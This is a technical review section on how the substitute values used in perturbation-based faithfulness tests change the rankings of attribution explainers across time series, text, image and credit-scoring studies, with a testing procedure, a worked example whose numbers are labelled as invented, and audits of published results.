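Substitute values can disturb a time series wherever they are inserted, so a large drop in the model's score after replacing the top-ranked time steps may be weak evidence for the ranking. In *Perturbation Effect*, Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022) argue that the usual test is misleading on time series because it ignores features with low attributions. They propose replacing those features as well and comparing the effects.

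Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use a score built on this comparison:

degradation score = average output when replacing the least important steps first − average output when replacing the most important steps first

A score near 1 is good, zero means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the supposedly unimportant steps mattered more. The tests replaced up to half of each recording.

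Baer and colleagues trained two kinds of network, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each of four public datasets: FordA and FordB (engine noise, 500 time steps), Wafer (sensor readings from chip manufacturing, 152 steps) and ElectricDevices (household electricity use, 96 steps). They used 300 recordings per class to test five explainers: gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients between the input and randomly chosen references.

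Three of their six substitutes are enough to show the pattern: zero (the mean, because the recordings are standardized), Gaussian noise with the recording's own mean and standard deviation, and a local average over the most recent tenth of the recording. The table gives the rank correlations between the orders these substitutes produce, calculated from the published scores.

| Dataset | Network | Zero and Gaussian noise | Zero and local average | Occlusion's place with zero, then noise |
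|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | ResNet | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1st, 1st |
| FordA | InceptionTime | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1st, 1st |
| FordB | ResNet | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1st, 1st |
| FordB | InceptionTime | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1st, 1st |
| Wafer | ResNet | −0.60 | 0.90 | 1st, 5th |
| Wafer | InceptionTime | −0.60 | −0.10 | 1st, 5th |
| ElectricDevices | ResNet | −0.60 | 1.00 | 1st, 4th |
| ElectricDevices | InceptionTime | −0.90 | 1.00 | 1st, 5th |

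On the Ford data, a tester would choose occlusion with any of the three substitute values. On Wafer, occlusion is the best of the five explainers when the substitute is zero and the worst when it is noise. Its score on InceptionTime falls from 0.278 with zero to −0.204 with noise, so by the noise test its ranking is worse than an uninformative one.

The noise averages zero, so on a linear model it would produce the same average drop as substituting zero. A difference in reference therefore can't explain this reversal, and the networks must be responding to something else, such as the jagged shape that noise gives to a smooth recording. This is the realism problem from the previous section, and here it affects the verdict much more than the choice between zero and a local average usually does.

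The reversal for ResNet on ElectricDevices is weaker evidence, because with noise as the substitute, all five scores lie between −0.010 and 0.009. The test barely separated the explainers, so their order may be close to random.

### When a substitute looks like one of the classes

The averages in that study hide a large difference between classes. To see how such a difference can arise, suppose a model classifies a machine recording as "fault" if any reading is above 2 and as "normal" otherwise. One faulty recording has a single reading of 3.

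Replacing that reading with zero changes the prediction to "normal", while replacing any other reading changes nothing, so the test can distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. For a normal recording, however, replacing readings with zero only produces another normal recording. The prediction stays the same whichever readings the tester replaces first, so every explanation gets a degradation score of zero.

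Substituting 3 turns a normal recording into a faulty one at the first replacement, wherever it is, and leaves a faulty recording faulty. The test then can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones in either class.

In general, a substitute that resembles one class can't move predictions away from that class. Baer and colleagues propose this as the cause of the differences they found, which they call class-dependent perturbation effects. To measure them, they subtract a penalty from the average score. With two classes it is

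class-adjusted score = average score − ½ × | average for class 1 − average for class 0 |

If the classes have equal numbers of recordings, this is the score of the class that did worse, so a reader can recover both class scores from the published averages. The following table gives both scores for occlusion on InceptionTime, assuming equal numbers.

| Dataset and substitute | Average score | Lower class | Higher class |
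|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB, zero | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer, zero | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |
| Wafer, Gaussian noise | −0.204 | −0.419 | 0.011 |

On FordA, all of occlusion's winning score comes from one class, so the test would give about the same result whether its explanations for the other class were excellent or worthless. On Wafer, one class scores close to zero with both substitutes, so the reversal described above comes almost entirely from recordings of a single class in each test.

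The mix of classes therefore affects the score. If an explainer scores 0.6 on faulty recordings and 0 on normal ones, its average is 0.3 when half the recordings are faulty and 0.03 when 5% are. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling equal numbers from each class. It would still affect a lender who tests explanations on a random sample of applications, only a few of which are refusals.

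#### Fixed offsets in both directions

Baer and colleagues also tried nine constant values from −2 to 2. Because the recordings are standardized, each value is a number of standard deviations from the recording's mean. These values are the closest published match to the small fixed sets described earlier, although the study scored each value separately and did not combine them. The table gives occlusion's class-adjusted scores on InceptionTime for five of the nine values.

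| Substitute | FordB | Wafer | ElectricDevices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − 2 | −0.056 | −0.374 | −0.114 |
| Mean − 1 | −0.076 | −0.337 | −0.021 |
| Mean | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.162 |
| Mean + 1 | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.123 |
| Mean + 2 | 0.005 | 0.030 | −0.005 |

On Wafer, occlusion's score is slightly positive when the substitute value is one standard deviation above the mean (mean + 1) and strongly negative when it is one standard deviation below (mean − 1). SmoothGrad scores −0.027 at mean + 1 and −0.006 at mean − 1, so it loses to occlusion with the first substitute and beats it with the second.

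This asymmetry is indirect evidence that some substitute values resemble one class. A more direct test would be to feed each network a recording made entirely of the substitute and check whether the class it predicts is the one with scores near zero.

### Recordings with known answers

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) followed up with *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, for which they built time series with the useful information in known places. Each series had 150 steps of random noise and one added pattern: a shift in level, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend. The pattern was either twice as strong or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0. The four patterns and two class differences gave eight datasets, on which they tested gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion with both types of network.

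They computed a degradation score for each explanation, using zero or noise resembling the background as the substitute. They also scored whether the highest attributions fell inside the pattern, adjusting this score so that random attributions would get about zero.

The two methods mostly gave different answers about which class had the better explanations. Class 1 did better on the location check in seven of the eight datasets, while class 0 did better on the replacement test in six. Within each dataset and class, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

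The substitute strongly affected the gap between classes. For integrated gradients on InceptionTime, with trends of different strengths, the scores were as follows.

| Substitute | Class 0 | Class 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.181 | 0.331 | 0.150 |
| Zero | −0.011 | 0.718 | 0.729 |

Someone who used zero as the substitute value would conclude that integrated gradients works very well for one class and not at all for the other. With noise, the difference between the classes is modest.

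Yet the ranking of the explainers often stayed the same when the substitute changed. On InceptionTime, when the two classes are averaged, integrated gradients ranked first, occlusion second and gradients third on all four wave and trend datasets with both substitutes. The order reversed on the pulses of different lengths, but with noise the three explainers were nearly tied, with scores within 0.006 of each other.

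Where the replacement test disagreed with the location check in this study, the replacement test was not necessarily wrong. The location check assumes that a model uses the whole pattern known to be in the data, but a network could recognize a shift in level from its edges alone. A faithful explanation would then mark only the edges. Baer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Deleting and replacing words

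*ICE* (2026), a study of seven language models, compares word deletion with "retrieval infill", which replaces words with others from the same distribution. For each method, it tests whether altering the words an explanation ranks highly has more effect than altering randomly chosen words.

The two methods' results differed by up to 44 percentage points. With deletion, 18 of the 56 English configurations were "anti-faithful", meaning the explanation did worse than the random choice. This would not have been visible in a score without the random comparison, because removing almost any word from a sentence changes a model's output a little.

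Neither method is a neutral standard for judging the other. Deletion can leave ungrammatical, out-of-distribution text. Infill produces more natural text, but the new words may carry some of the same information as the old ones, so the drop may be too small. *ICE* reports that infill usually gave the lower score, though not with GPT-2 on Hindi. Infill also failed outright on Hindi and Chinese with a DeepSeek model because of how that model tokenizes text.

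*ICE* recommends treating disagreement between methods as uncertainty about the explanation's quality. This is reasonable when both methods are meant to remove the same information, but less suitable when the substitutes test different things, as zero and a small offset do.

The 44-point figure is a maximum, not a typical gap. A gap in one explanation's score also doesn't mean that two explainers swapped ranks.

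### Images: what changes besides the substitute

For images, Picard and colleagues' ImageNet experiment remains the clearest case of deletion rankings that changed with the substitute. For comparison, Duan, Li and colleagues' older benchmark, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), ranked eight explainers on 26 combinations of dataset, network and removal order. It counted two rankings as strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8.

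| What changed | Strongly correlated pairs of rankings |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removing the least important pixels first instead of the most important | 0 of 9 |

Rankings varied a great deal even when the method of removing pixels stayed the same. They changed little between copies of one network saved at different points in its training, so the variation was not just random fluctuation.

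Duan and colleagues then filled the removed pixels with ROAD's noisy linear imputation. Across four of the network and dataset combinations, no two rankings became strongly correlated. A more realistic substitute therefore did not make verdicts transfer from one network or dataset to another, but this comparison does not measure how much the substitute changed the verdict within a single combination.

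Duan and colleagues ranked gradient times input first overall, integrated gradients second and DeepLIFT third. They attribute gradient times input's success to its stability under small changes. These explainers also commonly use zero as their reference value. If the tests filled removed pixels with zero too, as many image tests do, part of the explainers' success may come from sharing that value with the tests.

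### A test in which the order held

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that method rankings can be stable across substitutes. It introduces Ra-NEM, a small network that learns to rank pixels by directly optimizing the insertion and deletion scores, and compares it with RISE and integrated gradients on ConvNeXt, an image classifier, using three substitutes. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

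| Explainer | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The scores changed considerably. Ra-NEM lost 44% of its score when the substitute changed from zero to blur, but the three explainers ranked in the same order in all three columns. Møller and colleagues describe the ranking as apparently stable, which is correct for these three explainers.

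How far this carries over to other tests depends on which explainers they compare. Ra-NEM's first place is unsurprising, because its training used all three substitutes, chosen at random, and rewarded exactly what the test measures. Only the order of RISE and integrated gradients was really in doubt. RISE stayed ahead, but its lead fell from 0.128 with noise to 0.076 with zero and 0.038 with blur. A fourth explainer with a score between theirs could easily have changed places with one of them under a different substitute.

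This helps reconcile the result with that of Picard and colleagues, who tested the same combination of insertion and deletion with 12 explainers. Three explainers form only three pairs that could swap ranks, while 12 form 66, and many of those pairs will have similar scores. Picard and colleagues also tried a wider range of substitutes.

The classifier mattered more than the substitute in Møller and colleagues' results. Ra-NEM had the best score on three of the four networks they tested, including ConvNeXt, but came fifth on the older VGG16, where RISE had the best score by 0.139.

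### Conditions under which the order held or changed

A new substitute reverses the ranking of two explainers only when it changes the difference between their scores by more than the existing lead. If both scores fall by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, however large the fall. The published cases suggest that a reversal is more likely when the substitutes make the test measure different things, when one of them produces inputs unfamiliar to the model, when one resembles a class, or when the explainers' scores are already so close that a small change is enough.

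These studies can't show how often verdicts reverse in general. Some were designed to demonstrate instability and used substitutes that would reveal it, while Møller and colleagues were checking that their own method kept its lead. Most also report a single test without error ranges, so some changes in order, particularly between close scores, may be sampling noise.

| Comparison | Data | Substitutes | What happened to the order | Likely condition |
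|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | Iris table | Zero, average | Held exactly | Scores barely changed |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Adult table | Zero, average | First place held, the rest changed (0.26) | Explainers measure different quantities |
| Bhatt and colleagues | MIMIC table | Zero, average | Mostly held with sets of 10 (0.83), largely reversed with sets of 20 (−0.41) | Number of features replaced |
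| Barr and colleagues | Spambase table | Gaussian noise, marginal draws | Changed, and random attributions beat one real explanation with noise | Small offsets test sensitivity |
| Baer and colleagues | Ford time series | Zero, Gaussian noise | First place held, some changes below it (0.67 to 0.90) | Occlusion led with both |
| Baer and colleagues | Wafer and ElectricDevices time series | Zero, Gaussian noise | Largely reversed (−0.60 to −0.90) | Noise may create unfamiliar inputs; scores differ by class |
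| Baer and colleagues | All four time series datasets | Zero, local average | Held exactly in 6 of 8 cases | Similar substitutes |
| Baer and colleagues | Artificial waves and trends, InceptionTime | Zero, Gaussian noise | Held exactly, but the gap between classes changed | Noise matched the background |
| *ICE* | Text, seven language models | Deletion, retrieval infill | Scores differed by up to 44 points | Deletion distorts the text; infill may keep information |
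| Picard and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | 11 substitutes | Deletion rankings changed greatly | Many explainers, some extreme substitutes |
| Møller and colleagues | ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt | Noise, zero, blur | Held exactly, with smaller leads under blur | Three explainers with well-separated scores |

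## Running, reporting and auditing the test

A tester can't know in advance whether a ranking of explainers will hold when the substitute values change, so it is safest to decide what would count as a result before running the test.

### A procedure

1. Write the question as one sentence. "Which features account for the gap between this applicant's score and the average?" and "Which entries would change the score if someone mistyped them?" need different substitutes.
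2. List the substitutes that suit the question, with a reason for each. Two or three of different kinds are better than one. A substitute that answers another question can go in a side run, labelled as such.
3. Where the software allows it, give all the explainers the same reference, so that none wins just by sharing one with the test.
4. Fix every other setting and save the list with a date. It should cover the model version, the output (a probability or a raw score), the class, the formula and its good direction, how many features to replace at once, the treatment of signs, the sample of predictions and the random seeds.
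5. Run the code on a small linear model first, and check that SHAP gets its expected single-feature correlation of 1.00 with the mean as the substitute.
6. Check a sample of altered inputs for impossible or unfamiliar combinations.
7. Score a random ranking alongside the explainers.
8. Test every explainer on the same predictions, repeat with each substitute on the list, and put an interval on each difference between explainers.
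9. Call a ranking settled only if the same explainer leads with every substitute on the list and none of the intervals for its lead includes zero.

Shuffling each explanation's attributions among the features is an easy way to make the random ranking in step 7. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) used this kind of control on 30 sales series drawn at random from a panel of 174,685. It compared deletion and insertion curves in attribution order with curves in random order, and attribution order did much better on average in both tests.

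For deletion, however, the gap's standard deviation across series was about as large as its mean. With 30 series, that puts the mean about 5.5 standard errors above zero, so the average result is convincing. But if the gaps were normally distributed, the attribution order would do worse than random for about one series in six. The report should give the spread as well as the average, because this matters to anyone who relies on individual explanations.

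Testing every explainer on the same predictions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose two explainers' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.3 across 500 predictions and a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The 95% interval for the difference in their means is about ±0.017 if the tester subtracts the scores prediction by prediction, and about ±0.037 if the tester ignores the pairing. *CASE* (2025), which introduces an explainer for image classifiers, used a paired test to compare the drops in confidence after removing the top 5% of each image according to each explainer. If the test found no significant advantage, the new explainer was treated as not shown to be better.

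A report that compares many explainers can show which ones the test failed to separate. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explainers for models that read documents, uses critical difference diagrams to group explainers whose average ranks are statistically indistinguishable. On one task, two of its metrics, including infidelity, separated hardly any of the explainers, and the paper concludes that they gave no meaningful result there.

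*Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) offers simple measures of how much changing a setting reorders a ranking: Kendall's rank correlation, the average number of places moved, how often first place changes and how much the top two overlap. The study tests agreement with marked regions of an image, which is not faithfulness, but the same measures work for comparing substitutes.

### A worked report for 300 features

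Suppose a lender wants to choose between SHAP and integrated gradients for a neural network with 300 numeric features. The tester saves these settings before the run.

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Which features account for the gap between a refused applicant's risk score and the average? |
| Output | The network's risk score, where higher means riskier |
| Predictions | 500 refused applications, drawn at random from records held back from training |
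| Explainers | SHAP with marginal draws from 1,000 training records; integrated gradients from the training means |
| Control | SHAP's attributions, shuffled among the features |
| Score | Single-feature correlation of signed attributions with signed drops, averaged over applications; high is good |
| Suitable substitutes | The mean; the mean ± 1 standard deviation, equally weighted; quantiles at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, equally weighted |
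| Side run | Own value ± 0.1 standard deviations, combined into a slope |
| Queries | 3,001 per application, about 1.5 million in total |
| Rule for a winner | The same explainer leads with all three suitable substitutes, and no interval includes zero |

The explainers have different references here because the lender wants to compare them as its staff would use them. All the results below are invented.

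| Substitute | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Shuffled | SHAP's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.00 | −0.07 to −0.03 |
| Mean ± 1 standard deviation | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| Five quantiles | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.05 to 0.09 |
| Side run: own value ± 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.00 | −0.05 to −0.01 |

The conclusion could read: "Both explainers track the effects of single features far better than shuffled attributions do. The test does not show that either is better for this question, because integrated gradients leads with the mean and SHAP leads with quantiles. The test did not cover features that matter only in combination."

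The lender could average the three suitable rows and report that SHAP won by 0.75 to 0.74, but this would hide the most useful finding, which is that each method does best with the substitutes closest to its own reference. Integrated gradients measures from one imaginary applicant with average values, while SHAP averages over many real applicants. The result suggests that the question was ambiguous, because "the average" could mean the score of the average applicant or the average of all applicants' scores, and these differ on a nonlinear model.

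The lender can now pick one meaning, but it should say that it chose after seeing the results. Repeating the test on 500 new applications would not remove the suspicion that it picked the meaning to suit a favourite explainer, because the same explainer would probably win again. The lender has to base its choice on how people will use the explanations.

### Justifying the substitute

Shanklin and colleagues describe what such a reason can look like. They divide a faithfulness test into comparisons, assessment and aggregation, and the substitute belongs to the comparisons. Two tests that differ in these parts usually measure different quantities, so greater precision won't show which one to use.

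They look for reasons in what the explanation is meant to explain, the rules that govern it, and its purpose. For US credit-denial notices, all three support a reference close to the passing score. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, one of the two official example methods uses such a reference, and applicants can use the comparison to improve or correct their record.

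The rules support this choice but don't require it, because the official interpretation doesn't prescribe a method. According to the Federal Reserve, a lender that follows the official commentary in good faith has legal protection. A 2026 change to the regulation left the notice requirement in place.

Many possible references are "close to the passing score". In the earlier loan example, comparing the refused applicant, who scored 76, with the borderline applicant gave missed payments and debt as the two main reasons for refusal. Another applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 20 and two missed payments also scores exactly 60. Against that reference, income contributes 10 points, debt contributes 6 and missed payments contribute nothing. A lender can avoid picking one person arbitrarily by averaging over everyone at or slightly above the passing score, as the official example does.

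#### What the credit case leaves open

The setting doesn't determine how to treat features that act together. The Wells Fargo method groups related features into factors and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's and the reference's scores among them. Shanklin and colleagues test this with an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently of the other features.

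| Factor | Shapley share | Drop when replaced alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that lists two reasons based on Shapley shares would name late payments and inquiries. If the credit-use figure were a reporting error, correcting it would help this applicant more than fixing either of those factors, but nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

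Ranking features by single replacements can instead miss the pair with the larger joint effect. It would select credit history and credit use, although replacing both lowers the score by only 4, while replacing credit use and late payments lowers it by 7. Replacing one feature at a time also assigns no importance to either of two problems when each alone is enough to cause a penalty, as in the fraud model. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat joint effects, and they leave justifying the assessment and aggregation rules to future work.

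A lender can make the same division in its own report. It can justify the reference by citing the purpose of the notice and the official example, and describe its treatment of joint effects as a choice. It can also calculate how many notices would list different reasons under the alternative.

### Choosing settings to favour an explainer

A tester who chooses the settings after seeing the results can often find some that favour a particular explainer. If two explainers were equally good and five substitutes gave independent results, the tester's preferred explainer would win with at least one of them 31 times out of 32. Real results are not independent, so the chance is lower.

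In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) show how this could work in practice. They compared saliency, Kernel SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back through its layers to the input. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they changed only the substitute, from uniform noise to blurring. The scores are areas under deletion curves, so lower is better.

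| Explainer | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first. Both substitutes are common in published work, so a reader who saw only the second column would have no reason to suspect that the ranking depends on the substitute.

They then searched 18 combinations of settings on each of four image datasets: three substitutes, three sizes for the group of pixels replaced at each step, and attributions with or without normalization. Each search tried to raise one explainer's score relative to the other two. They could put any of the three explainers first on chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), and either LRP or saliency first on MNIST. On pictures of clothing and on ImageNet, saliency stayed first whichever explainer they tried to favor. The search may have missed some reversals because it maximized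 a difference in scores instead of a change in rank.

Changes in rank are better evidence than changes in score. Wickstrøm and colleagues report that a single explainer's score could improve by as much as 130%, but the scores are areas under a curve, which appear to grow with the number of steps. On MNIST, the settings chosen to favour saliency roughly doubled all three scores, and those chosen to favour Kernel SHAP roughly halved them, while the order stayed the same. Summing a curve over twice or half as many steps would have this effect without changing what the test measures.

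One proposed safeguard is the mean resilience rank. The tester ranks the explainers under every acceptable combination of settings and averages each explainer's ranks, so that a single favorable setting has less influence on the result. Across all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29 (standard deviation 0.14), Kernel SHAP 0.31 (0.31) and saliency 0.41 (0.30), where lower is better. Given these standard deviations, the gap between LRP and Kernel SHAP is weak evidence that LRP is better.

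The average depends on which settings count as acceptable, and Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a poor choice could make manipulation easier. The three-feature linear model shows how. With a one-unit offset, zero and the mean as substitutes, the deletion scores give these average ranks:

| Explainer | Average rank with three substitutes | After adding a two-unit offset |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.33 | 2.00 |
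| Gradient times input | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| SHAP | 2.00 | 2.25 |

Adding a second offset that tests almost the same thing as the first moves the gradient ahead of SHAP in the average. Averaging also ranks one of three explanations above the others when all three are exactly right. The tester should therefore decide beforehand which substitutes suit the question, average only over those, and report the separate results beside the average.

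### What the software and the checklists say

When a user sets up the faithfulness correlation, the explanation-metrics library Quantus prints a warning that the score is likely to be sensitive to the substitute value, the number of features replaced at once and the number of random sets. The same warning notes that normalizing the attributions may distort them. Readers of the resulting paper won't see any of this unless the tester reports it.

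A Quantus tutorial compares five substitutes (the mean, two kinds of random value, black and white) on a small image classifier. It prints ten of its 2,160 scores, which are correlations. All ten are between −0.063 and 0.048, and values this close to zero are a poor basis for ranking explainers. The tutorial's rank column also gives 1 to the lowest score, even though higher correlations are better, so a reader who took 1 to mean best would get the order backwards.

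Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They treat dependence on a reference as a fault only when researchers fail to state the reference, or when they present the result as the only correct one. Their list mainly covers the explanation, but a tester can extend it to the replacement test.

| What the checklist asks for | What to add for a replacement test |
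|---|---|
| Model and output explained | Whether the test follows the same output and class |
| Definition and grouping of features | Which features the test replaces together, and how it treats signs |
| Baseline or reference | The substitute values, their weights and the records they come from |
| What a missing feature means | Whether the test uses fixed values, marginal draws or conditional draws |
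| Path or sampling design | How many features the test replaces at each step |
| Mathematical properties the explainer satisfies | Whether the score needs slopes or total contributions |
| Approximation, seeds and uncertainty | Number of predictions and draws, and intervals on the differences |
| Sanity checks | The random ranking's score |
| A faithfulness or stability metric | The formula and its good direction |
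| Known weaknesses in this setting | Results of the realism checks |

The additions in the third row matter most because the checklist covers the explainer's reference but not the test's substitute. One of its two model answers gives an insertion score of 0.74 for integrated gradients on images but omits what filled the missing pixels. It lists a blurred image as the explainer's reference, but the test may have used a different substitute. Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal that no professional body has adopted.

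One sanity check is to randomize the model's weights and confirm that the attributions change. Møller and colleagues ran a version of this check on 100 images. It can expose an explainer whose attributions don't depend on what the model has learned, but passing it doesn't show that the feature ranking is right.

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a similar document for people who invent a metric. The card records what the metric assumes, how its inventors validated it, how someone could game it and where it is known to fail.

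### Auditing a published result

A reader can often find problems in a published test without running any code. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, test SHAP and LIME on models that predict the severity of chronic malnutrition in regions of Madagascar. The data have 83 features, 253 records and four classes. The test replaces the top k features with their means and calculates

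fidelity = 1 − | f(x) − f(x with the top k replaced) | / ( |f(x)| + a tiny constant )

A good first check on any formula is to try the extreme cases. If replacing the top features doesn't change the output, the fraction is zero and the fidelity is 1, while the fidelity is about 0 if the output falls to zero. A faithful explanation should therefore get a low value, but the paper says that a value near 1 means the prediction shifted noticeably. A few sentences later it contradicts this and agrees with the formula, saying that outputs which barely change push the values towards 1.

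The published numbers are consistent with the formula. On the neural network, fidelity for LIME falls from 0.984 with three features replaced to 0.734 with 82 replaced. By the formula, replacing LIME's top three features changed the output by 1.6% on average, while replacing SHAP's top three changed it by 16.1%. This suggests that LIME's top three matter less than SHAP's, although Ralinirina and colleagues take LIME's 0.984 as a sign that its top three matter.

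The mistake carries over into the paper's final Trust Score, which is the average of fidelity and robustness. Robustness measures how little the explanation changes when the tester adds noise to the input. Because of the mistake, explanations whose top features have little effect get a higher Trust Score. For SHAP on XGBoost, a model built from boosted decision trees, fidelity is 0.620 and robustness is 0.978, which average to the published 0.799. The right-hand columns below show the result of replacing fidelity with 1 minus fidelity.

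| Model | SHAP, published | LIME, published | SHAP, reversed fidelity | LIME, reversed fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.850 | 0.756 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| XGBoost | 0.799 | 0.640 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Neural network | 0.729 | 0.812 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

On the neural network, the correction moves SHAP ahead of LIME. It also overturns the paper's finding that regularization (restricting a model during training so that it fits the data less closely) raised the Trust Score for all six combinations of model and explainer. With reversed fidelity, regularization lowers three of the scores and barely changes the other three. The corrected scores are still not a good way to compare models, because a model that reacts strongly to any replacement will score higher whatever the explainer does.

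#### What the flat 0.620 can mean

On XGBoost, SHAP's fidelity is 0.620 whether the test replaces 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 features, and LIME's is between 0.620 and 0.622. A fidelity of 0.620 means an average change of 38%. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute the near-constant scores to an overconfident model whose output shifts by the same amount whichever features they remove. But if overconfidence kept the output from changing, fidelity would be near 1. They also replaced only top-ranked features, so the data can't show that other features would have had the same effect.

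At least two other explanations fit the numbers. The top three features may determine the prediction almost entirely, so that replacing the rest has no further effect. The inputs include malnutrition phases and child stunting rates, which may be close to the quantity being predicted. In that case, the flat line would be a success for both explainers, since both ranked the decisive features in their top three.

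The average may also combine records that respond very differently. For example, the mean would be 0.62 if replacing the top three features sent the output to zero for 38% of the records and left it unchanged for the rest. This could happen if the model assigns a record of average feature values to one particular class, because records already in that class would keep their prediction.

Two quick checks would help distinguish these cases. One is to print the fidelity of each of the 30 tested records and see whether the values cluster near 0 and 1. The other is to replace three random features. If that gives a fidelity close to 1, the explainers have found features that matter. If it also gives about 0.620, the test doesn't separate good rankings from bad ones.

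Other details also limit what the test can show:

- Replacing 82 of 83 features leaves almost nothing for the explainer's ranking to affect, and SHAP and LIME differ by at most 0.001 at that level on every model.
- The paper doesn't say which class's output the formula uses. If the output starts near zero, a small rise can make the fidelity negative.
- SHAP gave zero to every feature for some XGBoost records. All zeros would normally mean that the output was average. That would be odd for the confidently predicted class, but ordinary for a class the model almost never predicts.
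- The 95% intervals come from only ten resamples, which is too few to locate the ends of an interval.

These problems don't affect the robustness results, which don't depend on the fidelity formula. Ralinirina and colleagues also advise caution about Trust Scores for overfitted models.

### Warning signs

| Sign in a published test | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The report says "baseline" or "zero" without giving values in the feature's own units | Readers can't tell which question the test asked |
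| The report gives the explainer's reference but not the test's substitute | The winner may have shared its reference with the test |
| One substitute, with no reason for choosing it | The tester may have picked it after seeing the results; try another that suits the question |
| No random ranking | A large drop may be what any replacement would cause |
| Random attributions beat a real explainer | The test and the explainer measure different things, or the altered inputs are unfamiliar to the model |
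| The best possible score occurs when the output doesn't change, in a test of top-ranked features | The formula or its interpretation is backwards |
| The score stays flat as the test replaces more features | A few features decide everything, the average hides all-or-nothing cases, or the code has a bug |
| The test replaces nearly every feature at once | The score describes the model more than the explanation |
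| All scores double or halve together when a setting changes | The formula depends on the number of steps |
| Every attribution for an input is zero | The explainer may have used the wrong class, and any ranking of the features is arbitrary |
| One average covers all classes | The result may come from a single class |
| A lead of a few hundredths without a paired interval | The order may be sampling noise |
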